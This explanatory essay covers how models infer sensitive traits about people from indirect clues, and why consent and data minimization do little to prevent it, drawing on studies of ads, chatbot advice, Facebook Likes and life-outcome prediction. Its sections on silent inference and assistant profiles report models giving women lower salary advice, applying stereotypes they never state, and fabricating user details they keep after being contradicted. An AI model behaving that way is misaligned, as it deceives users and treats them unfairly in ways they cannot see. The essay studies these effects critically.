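Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts from odds of 2 to 1 that a user is a man. In its training text, questions about Linux servers are four times as common from men as from women, and the phrase "as a mother of two" is a thousand times as common from women. Amina, a network engineer in Lagos, has written both. If the two clues are independent, the odds that she is a man are:

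2 × 4 × 1/1000 = 0.008

The model therefore assigns a probability of more than 99% to her being a woman. If a privacy filter deletes the message about her children, which was the only one that would have corrected the assumption, the factor of 1/1000 disappears. The odds become 2 × 4 = 8, an 89% probability that she is a man. If a male colleague asks the same Linux question, the model assigns the same 89% probability to his being a man, and so correctly infers what the filter was supposed to hide.

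The filter could also delete the Linux question, but the initial odds of 2 to 1 would remain. A log without technical questions would also be of little use for studying how engineers use chatbots.

Filters also miss many clues. Llama had judged each remaining message harmless on its own, but together those messages still contained a language, a currency and a set of interests. People often talk about their mental health indirectly, which a filter may miss, but a model can work out what they mean. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested such inferences on 240 synthetic conversations. When the model tried to infer a mental health detail, its first guess was right 75% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95% of the time. Real patients may be less clear than synthetic ones.

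Users could try to rewrite their messages to hide the clues, but they would have to recognize them first. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Inference from ads

A language model can try to infer facts about people from the ads they see, even if they have written nothing. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers choose audiences by health causes, religious practices, political beliefs or sexual orientation. But its software still selects ads for each person based on how similar people have behaved, so the ads reflect what Facebook has already learned about that person.

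*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested what a language model could infer about people from the ads Facebook showed them. A browser plugin installed by 891 Australian volunteers recorded 435,314 ad views between 2021 and 2023, which the researchers divided into browsing sessions of 3 to 50 ads. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each ad's text and images. It then used the descriptions from each session to guess the user's gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred party, and summarized its reasons. Finally, it combined each user's summaries into a single profile.

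The final profile had the right gender for 75% of users, the right age bracket out of seven for 41%, and the right political party out of five options for 40%. Its age estimates were off by less than one bracket on average. It was right about income for 9%, no better than giving everyone the same answer.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with guesses based on Australian census and election data. The model does much better than those guesses, but they are a weak baseline because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the most common party in the national data was right for only 3% of the volunteers. Always guessing the more common gender in the census was right for 36%, so always guessing the other would have been right for 64%. The model was right about gender for 75%, which is 11 percentage points better.

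The researchers also asked six people to guess users' traits from the ads in 100 sessions. The people got gender right 74% of the time, about the same as the best newer models, GPT-5 (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the people on education (51% against 34%) and employment (53% against 38%). The comparison isn't quite equal, because the people saw the ad images while the models received written descriptions. More worryingly, the automated method cost 223 times less. Many ad blockers and coupon finders already have permission to read the pages a user visits, so a dishonest developer could collect the ads without asking for new permissions.

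### Silent inference

In all of these studies, someone asked the model for a guess, but a chatbot can also act on a guess that nobody requested. A silent inference is one that shapes a system's behaviour but is never stated in its output, so a user who gets different advice because of it has no obvious way to find out.

In an article for a general audience, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that a model is more likely to recommend nursing over medicine to someone who does ballet than to someone who wrestles. The example comes from an experiment in their 2025 paper. To imitate ChatGPT's ability to store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations, they gave GPT-5 a user's favourite sports as a stored memory. They then asked it to choose between two jobs for the user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. It chose the male job 82.7% of the time when the sports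 were associated with men, and 62.5% of the time when they were associated with women.

When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more information about them. A company that checked only for explicit stereotyping would have found little wrong. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 first guessed the user's gender or linked the sports directly with the jobs. Either way, a hobby changed the advice because of what the model had learned about other people with that hobby.

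*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found a similar effect in advice on negotiating a job offer. The researchers sent 80,000 queries to four models about candidates with the same qualifications and jobs, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

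The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. The odds of parental leave ranking higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for remote work was about the same. Company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. None of the prompts mentioned children or what the candidate wanted. The model hardly had to infer gender, since a name and a pronoun are fairly clear clues, but it also assumed that a woman would care more about parental leave and less about shares. An individual woman might well want the leave, but she would probably not notice that the model had ranked something else lower.

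A model can also narrow the choices it offers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the range of suggestions in answers for 50 invented users with the range in a generic answer. For female users, the model tended to suggest freelance photography or selling crafts, and it covered higher-level careers less fully.

Political views can affect answers in the same way. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts either Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. When asked about other subjects, ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican accounts, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic ones. The study used only three accounts and eight questions,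 and the opinions were much stronger clues than most people would give in an everyday request, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Identity or topic?

For these experiments, researchers chose names, sports or opinions because they pointed clearly to a group. Ordinary conversations usually give less clear evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took about 34,500 real conversations from two public collections whose participants had described themselves. They added unrelated questions to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for, whether to see a doctor or whether a landlord's demand was legal. They then compared three open models' answers across groups of users.

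The differences between groups were small. Where the salary gap was significant, it averaged about $360 between the two groups furthest apart. The recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to infer seven facts about each user from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 identified Black users' race about 99% of the time when the users stated it, but less than 2% of the time from the content of a conversation alone.

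Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the subject of the conversation predicted the models' advice better than the user's identity did. The models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel, and lower ones after a chat about job hunting or budget travel. Some of the connections make little sense. For instance, people who had talked about their pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

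Topics can still act as proxies, because different groups talk about different things. Younger participants discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries for them, so a model can treat young people differently without estimating anyone's age. But topics account for only part of the gap between groups. When the researchers included topics in their statistical model, the influence of demographic details fell by about 14% on average.

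These findings are compatible with those of Zaman and Garimella, whose model had months of messages from each person, while Kimi had only one conversation. In one of the two collections of conversations, the researchers who gathered them also supplied most of the opening questions, so the topic revealed little about the user. Born and colleagues found much larger salary gaps, but their prompts contained very little besides a name and pronouns. A chatbot that remembers its users will probably have both a name and months of messages.

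### Profiles that assistants make up

An assistant with a memory can also store its own guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how far models go beyond what a user has told them. They invented 150 users and gave each of 12 models three facts about each user. One of their examples is a software engineer who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then had to do six personal tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment.

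A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four types. The examples here are about the software engineer.

| Type of claim | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: repeats what the user said | Goes rock climbing | 26% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step from it | Would like a chalk bag | 32% |
| Stereotype: relies on what people in a group are like | Has a modern, functional apartment | 11% |
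| Fabricated: has no basis in the facts | Has a few plants and warm lighting | 31% |

The last two types made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels and chose the same type for 90% of them. Only the stereotypes are clearly group inference, and they were the smallest category. Fabricated details may not come from any real pattern, though they are worded as confidently as the other claims.

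Some of the tasks almost required the models to make things up. A model asked to describe an apartment it knows nothing about must either invent details or refuse, and 58% of the claims in that task were stereotypes or fabrications. The figure was 27% for the birthday present, which a model could choose from the user's stated hobbies. The models were more cautious when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer from the three facts than when they wrote on the user's behalf. Claude judged fewer than 5% of the direct answers to be wrong.

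In a small trial with two invented users, the researchers also had the models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Two models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, ended up with more than 120 inferred details per user. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier entries, which partly explains the growth. But they found no case in which a model withdrew a guess because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept it after the seventh, in which the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

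## How often are such inferences right about one person?

Most of the figures so far describe how often a model is right across hundreds or thousands of people. Someone whom a model has labelled as pregnant, ill or gay might instead want to know what share of the people given that label actually fit it. When the attribute is rare, that share can be as low as one in seven, even for a model that looks accurate by other measures.

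### What the base rate does to accuracy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 10,000 people for an illness that 2% of them have. Its model flags 80% of those who are ill and wrongly flags 10% of those who are not.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged people are ill, or about 14%. There are 49 healthy people for every ill one, so when 10% of the healthy people are wrongly flagged, they far outnumber the ill people who are correctly flagged.

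The model classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 people correctly, so the company could still advertise that it is right about 90% of people, although a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98%. A flagged person has more reason to care about the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, which depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the population had the illness, the same model would be right about 47% of the people it flagged. If half the population had it, the figure would be 89%. An inference about someone's gender is therefore usually more likely to be right than one about a rare illness, even if the clues are equally strong.

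### Calibrated scores

Many models give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the people who score 30% have the attribute, and likewise for every other score. The lookalike model's score of 0.89 for diabetes was not calibrated, because only about 40% of the people with that score had the condition.

Calibration is useful, but a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between people. If a model gave all 10,000 people in the screening example a 2% chance of being ill, its scores would be perfectly calibrated. A model that gave 14% to the 1,140 flagged people and 0.45% to everyone else would also be calibrated and much more informative, although each flagged person would still probably be healthy.

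The supermarket's software gave Hanna, the piano teacher, a 40% chance of having diabetes. If that score is calibrated, about 40 of every 100 customers who get it have diabetes, but the score can't show whether Hanna is one of them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, explain why. A model has to give the same prediction to everyone whose recorded details are the same, and the best it can do is predict their average. They split the expected error into two parts:

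E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is the model's data about a person, Y is the truth and f(X) is the prediction. The last term, called learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for people with the same X. A better algorithm or more contributors can reduce it. The term before it, irreducible error, comes from differences among people who look identical in the data. If 40% of the customers with Hanna's shopping habits have diabetes, their irreducible error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, however good the algorithm is. The supermarket could reduce it only by learning more about Hanna.

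### What an AUC of 0.88 means

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is a well-known early study of group inference. It used Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. The researchers recruited 58,466 American volunteers through a Facebook app that collected their Likes and profiles. Some volunteers also took personality and intelligence tests or answered surveys. The researchers made a table of who had liked which of 55,814 things, then condensed each person's row to at most 100 numbers, much as the French recommender condensed people's shared links to 12. They used logistic regression to predict yes-or-no attributes from those numbers, and tested it on volunteers whose answers they had held back.

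Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on more popular Likes that were weaker clues, such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

| What the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
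| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and straight women | 0.75 |
| Users whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". This means that if someone picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would rank them correctly 88% of the time, but an observer in real life usually has only one man to judge. A reader could easily misunderstand the figure to mean that the model classifies 88% of men correctly, or that 88% of the men it labels gay are gay.

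AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. In the screening example, suppose someone picks one ill person and one healthy person at random. The model flags only the ill one in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of such pairs. In another 26%, it flags both or neither, and a coin toss would identify the ill person in half of those. Its AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, the same as for Democrats and Republicans, even though 86% of the people the model flags are healthy.

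Kosinski and colleagues don't report how often their model is right when it flags a man as gay, but a rough estimate is possible. In their sample, 4.3% of men (43 in every 1,000) were labelled as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow two bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off low enough to flag 34 of the 43 gay men would also flag about 197 straight men, so only 15% of the flags would be right. With a stricter cut-off that flagged half of the gay men, about a third of the flags would be right.

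The volunteers may also have been easier to classify than most people. The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles, so they tested the model only on people who had filled it in. Someone who hides their orientation may be more careful about what they like on Facebook.

For attributes measured on a scale, the researchers report correlations between predicted and actual values. These ranged from 0.75 for age to 0.17 for satisfaction with life, with intelligence at 0.39. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, so they account for 56% of the variation in age, 15% in intelligence and 3% in life satisfaction.

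### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well life outcomes could be predicted from data more detailed than Likes. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had spoken to parents, teachers and the children, visited their homes and given the children tests. This produced 12,942 variables for each family, covering birth to age nine.

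The organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. They gave participants the answers for half of the families and kept back the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The organizers scored them by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

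A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, three of them about the mother at the time of the birth, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the largest errors for evictions and layoffs were for the families that had experienced them.

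The results differ from those of the Facebook study partly because the two used different measures. The screening model has an AUC of 0.85 but an R² of just under 0.10, if its scores of 14% and 0.45% are calibrated. The tasks also differed. Kosinski and colleagues inferred facts that were already true and could influence what people liked, while the Challenge teams had to predict what would happen to a family up to six years after most of the data ended. Most of the sensitive attributes that worry people, such as religion or sexual orientation, are already true of a person when the inference is made, but lenders and child-protection agencies often want to know what will happen later.

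Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The winning model for school grades had predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. That term he had worked in the basement and played video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

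*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what test scores can prove about machine learning, accepts the conclusion that predictions made with the kind of data usually available will often beat chance but probably remain poor. It cautions against concluding from the Challenge that lives are inherently unpredictable, because some outcomes may be much more predictable than the six tested there, and richer data might help.

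### Can AI infer everything from everything?

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which they find among both AI enthusiasts and privacy scholars. If it could, laws that give special protection to health or religious data would have little point, since any harmless detail would reveal the same facts. They call giving up on such categories privacy nihilism and argue that many of the studies that seem to justify it are flawed.

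Their main objection is to what they call conceptual overfitting, in which researchers force a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model learns accidental quirks of its training data. The researchers may choose the data because they are easy to get. They then choose a label for each person that is easy to collect. Finally, they treat a high accuracy score as proof that the model works, without explaining why the data should reveal the concept.

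One of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples is a study that claimed to find signs of depression in Instagram photos. The researchers paid online workers to complete a standard depression questionnaire, divided them into depressed and healthy groups by their answers, and trained a model on the colours in their photos. Doctors use such questionnaires alongside interviews, medical histories and physical examinations, so at best the model learned to predict a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis.

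They also criticize "proxy hopping", in which one inference becomes the basis for another. For example, a phone's motion sensor suggests that its owner is walking, and the way they walk suggests their mood. If the first step were right 90% of the time and the second 60%, both would be right only 54% of the time, assuming their errors were independent.

The argument is strongest for attributes that are hard to define or measure, because a test can only show how well a model reproduces its labels. The Facebook study has the same problem, since its researchers assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures. The argument is weaker when there is a clear fact to check, such as pregnancy, for which Target had due dates in its registry. A correlation can also improve a guess when nobody can explain it, like the one between intelligence and liking curly fries, although a correlation that nobody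 understands may disappear without warning.

A dispute over a 2017 study by Kosinski and Yilun Wang illustrates this limit. They claimed that AI could infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation from facial images* describes a reanalysis in which a few yes-or-no questions about how people presented themselves did almost as well as the software. This is a good reason to doubt that the model had learned anything about the shape of gay people's faces. But a man whom the software correctly identified as gay would still be exposed, even if it relied on his glasses rather than the shape of his jaw.

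Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI's ability to draw inferences creates serious problems for privacy laws based on types of data. But they argue that this ability has limits, and more recent evidence supports them.

### Which attributes are predictable, and do better models help?

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested the "everything from everything" claim almost directly in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They returned to the Fragile Families data and trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

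A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The best results were for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62), body mass index (0.59) and skin colour (0.58), and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly, and a simple record from a few years earlier often predicted them well. For income, one earlier variable did as well as the most elaborate model. Across all outcomes, the elaborate models improved on a single variable by a median of 0.01. The researchers chose not to predict two answers closely related to sexual orientation because they foresaw harmful uses for such a model and no helpful ones.

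These models learned from only about 2,000 families, so a larger dataset might have given better results. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict, from information up to 2020, which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams had government records on about six million people, including their work, income, housing and relatives. In that population, 15% had a child. The best model identified 64% of them, and 55% of the people it flagged had a child. Adding more people to the training data made little difference beyond about 100,000.

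Two of the entries used newer methods. One was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of life events. The other was a large language model trained further on life histories written as text. Both had an F1 score of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winner, which used a conventional method based on decision trees.

Other teams used a survey with known outcomes for fewer than 1,400 people, and their best model was right for about 91% of the people it flagged. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the difference. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the best models on the same people, the one based on government records still made larger errors. The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they planned to have children. When the researchers removed those answers, the predictions became much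 worse.

Chance also limits how accurate any model can be, because couples who start trying at the same time may conceive years apart. The researchers simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that chance in these events alone would limit even a model with very good information to an F1 score of about 0.88 to 0.96 on the government data. The best real model scored far lower, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as missing information or chance in other parts of people's lives.

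A language model did improve predictions in another study, *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which wrote out the life histories of about 65,000 Germans as text and used them to train an existing model with 24 billion parameters. Given part of someone's history, the model predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It got the type of event right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Timing improved greatly, but the model was still wrong about the event, the age or both in nearly two-thirds of cases. The task was also easier in one respect than predicting births, because the model was told that some event would follow.

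Better modelling therefore narrows the gap on some tasks, but in the Dutch contest, better information about the person mattered more. This may be important for chatbots, because users often tell them about their plans. Someone who discusses their hopes for a family with a chatbot may give it the information that the government records lacked. But the chatbot would then be relying partly on what the person had disclosed, and less on group inference.

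### When a wrong guess costs little

An inference can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. Suppose the company in the screening example sells a treatment. Each advertisement costs 50 cents to send, and each one that reaches an ill person earns $20 on average. Writing to all 10,000 people would earn $4,000 and cost $5,000, a loss of $1,000. Writing only to the 1,140 flagged people would earn $3,200 and cost $570, a profit of $2,630, even though 86% of them are not ill.

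In general, acting on a guess pays when

probability of being right × gain if right > cost of acting

Here the company makes money on anyone whose chance of being ill is above 2.5%. It therefore has a clear financial reason for its cut-off, although Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the choice of cut-off "essentially arbitrary" in models that conceptually overfit. A surgeon would need much stronger evidence before operating, because a mistake could be disastrous for the patient and costly for the hospital. The company counts the cost of postage but not any trouble the letter causes if a relative opens it.

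Weak inferences are also useful for deciding whom to investigate further. Someone looking for ill people would need to check about seven people to find one with the model, compared with 50 without it. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that such predictions could endanger people's freedom or lives, even when the predictions were wrong. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, police who stopped men at random from a population like the Facebook sample would question about 23 for each gay man they found. Using the stricter of the two cut-offs estimated above, they would question about three, two of whom would be straight.

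## Why do consent and data minimization fail to stop them?

Someone who doesn't want a company to draw conclusions about them can refuse consent or share as little as possible. Either choice may limit what the company knows about that person, but it has very little effect on the pattern the company has learned from other people. A company can learn such a pattern from surprisingly few people.

### The tyranny of the minority

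Barocas and Nissenbaum call this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM, 2014). When a few people reveal a sensitive fact, a company can infer it about everyone with similar habits, including the many who would never have revealed it. Their example is the baby-shower registry at Target, which must have covered a tiny proportion of Target's customers.

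A calculation shows how small the minority can be. Suppose a supermarket has a million customers with similar shopping habits, and 30% of them have depression. Only 1% of the million, or 10,000 people, agree to tell the supermarket whether they do. If those 10,000 are typical, the usual 95% margin of error on its estimate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009

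The margin of error is 0.9 percentage points, so the estimate will probably fall between 29.1% and 30.9%. If all million customers answered, the supermarket would know the exact share among them, and the margin would be 0.09 points when it applied the figure to similar people elsewhere or in the future. The refusal of 990,000 people therefore widens the margin by less than one percentage point.

The refusals matter even less for a prediction about one customer. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and having only 10,000 contributors adds an average of 0.21/10,000, or 0.000021. Even if everyone else had consented, the supermarket would have been almost exactly as unsure about any one customer.

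Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that refusing consent protects a person less as the people who do consent come closer to a representative sample. They also doubt that clearer privacy notices would help, because even someone who understood a notice perfectly would be making a decision that affects what the company can infer about others.

Refusals can still make estimates for small groups less precise. If the supermarket split the million customers into 1,000 groups by age, district and diet, 1% of each group would be ten people, and the margin of error would be about 28 points. A model such as logistic regression partly avoids this problem by learning the weight of each detail from all the groups at once, but it may miss patterns specific to a small minority.

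Google Analytics, a service for measuring website traffic, includes a mild version of this kind of inference as a standard feature. When visitors decline cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a browser, Analytics estimates their behaviour from that of "similar users who accept", according to Google's help page *Behavioural modelling for consent mode*. To qualify, a site needs at least 1,000 consenting users a day on seven of the previous 28 days. The estimates go into totals, such as the number of daily users, and site owners can't use them to build advertising audiences or examine individual users.

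The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and required websites to ask for consent, made it possible to test what happens when some people withdraw. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examined a company that predicts which visitors to travel websites will buy something. The paper compared European sites with sites elsewhere and estimated that the law reduced the number of cookies the company saw by 12.5%. The company's model did not become significantly worse at telling buyers from other visitors.

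The people who opted out gained some protection, because the company could no longer observe them and had no data to score. But the model still worked on everyone else. The test removed only an eighth of the data and used a model that predicted purchases, so it can't show what would happen to predictions of illness or religion if most people refused.

### When the people who answer are unusual

The supermarket's 0.9-point margin of error depends on the 10,000 contributors being typical. People with depression may be less willing to say so. If they are half as likely to answer as other customers, they will make up only 17.6% of the answers instead of 30%. The margin of error will still be less than one point, so the supermarket will be confident in a wrong figure. Collecting more answers the same way won't correct it.

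Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, shows that even a slight difference in willingness can ruin a large sample. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a blog post, summarizes one of his examples. Suppose a poll of 2.3 million Americans asks whether they will vote for Donald Trump, and his supporters are 0.1 percentage points less likely to answer. The poll is then only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Meng writes the error as a product:

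error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, σ measures how much people differ in the trait, and ρ is the correlation between having the trait and answering. When 1% of the population answers, the middle term multiplies the correlation by about 10. In the election example ρ is about 0.005 and σ is about 0.5, which gives an error of 2.5 percentage points.

This gives people who refuse only limited protection, because an advertiser often needs only a ranking. Suppose depressed customers are half as likely to contribute data as other customers with the same shopping habits. The supermarket's estimated odds of depression will then be half the true odds for every customer. True odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 2, and true odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8. The order stays the same, so an advertiser that wants the 1% of customers most likely to be depressed will reach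 the same people. The supermarket could also correct the odds if it learned the true base rate of depression from a health survey.

Selective refusal makes inferences less accurate, especially when people who disclose a trait live differently from those who hide it. The study of Facebook Likes may have had this problem with sexual orientation.

### Why people sell their data too cheaply

People agree to share their data even though it can reveal a lot about others. Economists explain this with data externalities, the costs or benefits that one person's disclosure has for other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people whose characteristics are correlated. A version with two people and invented prices shows how the market goes wrong.

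Clara and Ben each have a private number, such as a score for their risk of an illness, and the correlation between the two numbers is 0.9. Each also has data that imperfectly reveals their own number. In the model, the platform's knowledge of a person is the reduction in the expected squared error of its estimate. It is 0 when the platform knows only the average and 1 when it knows the person's number exactly.

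If only Clara sells her data, the platform's knowledge of her rises to 0.5. Its knowledge of Ben also rises, to 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, although he has sold nothing. If Ben then sells too, his own data adds:

(1 − L)² / (2 − L) = (1 − 0.405)² / (2 − 0.405) ≈ 0.22

L is what the platform already knows about him from Clara's data. If she hadn't sold it, his own data would have added 0.5, so her sale has more than halved the privacy he can still protect.

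Suppose Clara and Ben would each want $200 to let the platform know everything about them, but that knowledge is worth only $100 per person to the platform. It would then be better overall if neither sold. The platform offers them $45 each. If Clara expects Ben to sell, selling her own data would give up only another 0.22 × $200 = $44 worth of her privacy, so she accepts. Ben reasons the same way and accepts too.

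The platform now has 63% of what there is to know about each of them. Each has lost about $125 of privacy for $45, and the platform has paid $90 for information worth $125. Both understood the offer, and neither could have done better by refusing alone. The low price therefore doesn't show that they cared little about privacy, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from the low prices people accept for their data in real markets.

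The model assumes that people know how closely they resemble one another and can put a price on privacy. In practice, nobody tells them how close the resemblance is, and they usually get a free service instead of cash. But a customer who is one of millions has even less effect than Ben on what a company can infer, so they have even less reason to withhold their data. In the model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

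Better information alone wouldn't solve the problem either. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) assumes that consumers understand exactly what they are agreeing to. It finds that a monopoly platform can still collect too much data if the resulting loss of privacy for people who stay away is large enough. Staying away then protects them less, so more of them join.

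Choi and colleagues also find that requiring people to opt in may fail if the company can offer a discount to those who agree. Banning the discount helps. If sharing data strongly affects other people, they suggest also banning the collection of some types of data, even with consent.

Sharing data may also benefit one person and harm another. *What Your Data Discloses About Others*, a 2023 article from Bits & Bäume, describes the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's distinction between "vertical" relations, which connect a person to the company that collects their data, and "horizontal" ones, which connect people whose data is used to make predictions about one another. Consent covers only the vertical relation. Someone with a secure job may agree to share data in return for a benefit, and the resulting model may then count against a job applicant who was never asked for consent.

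### When refusing is a clue

Refusing to share data can make an unfavourable inference more likely, as when a job applicant declines a drug test. Choi and colleagues give the example of car insurers that offer a discount to drivers who install a device to record how they drive. Careful drivers are more likely to accept, so insurers can infer that those who decline are riskier and charge them more. Refusal becomes a proxy for risk because of how other drivers behave.

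*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in machine learning. In its example, a health insurer asks every customer for basic details, such as age and state, and invites them to share more through a fitness app. Suppose 1,000 customers have the same basic details. The 600 who use the app cost the insurer an average of $2,000 a year, and the 400 who don't cost $3,000. An ordinary model can learn that missing app data means higher costs, and will then predict $3,000 for anyone who doesn't share it, instead of the $2,400 average for all 1,000 customers.

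In tests on real data, Leemann and colleagues found that predictions for people who withheld optional information could be almost 20% worse for them than their basic details justified. They propose a rule called Protected User Consent:

- If a person withholds the optional data, predict the average for everyone with the same basic details, whether or not those people shared.
- If a person shares the optional data, use it to make the best prediction.

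The insurer would therefore predict $2,400 for a customer who declined the app. The researchers prove that predicting this way is, on average, at least as accurate as ignoring the optional data for everyone. They also show how to train many kinds of models to do this by adding to the training data.

However, the insurer would lose money if it charged what the rule predicts. It would collect $2,000 from each of the 600 app users and $2,400 from each of the others, a total of $2.16 million, but pay out $2.4 million. It would have to raise prices or give app users a smaller discount. The rule also works only if the insurer chooses or is made to follow it, and it blocks only the inference from the blank field. The insurer still infers the $2,400 from data about other people of the same age and state.

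### How little a target needs to reveal

Data minimization can limit data about the contributors, the target or both. Limiting the number of contributors has little effect on accuracy. If the supermarket halved its 10,000 contributors, its margin of error would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. In the Dutch contest to predict births, adding people beyond about 100,000 made little difference. Removing details from everyone's records may not help much either, as Facebook's modified lookalike tool showed.

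On the target's side, Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, asked how much a person needs to reveal before a trained model's answer is settled. In their example, a bank calculates a score for each loan applicant from three details, each on a scale from −1 to 1:

score = job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

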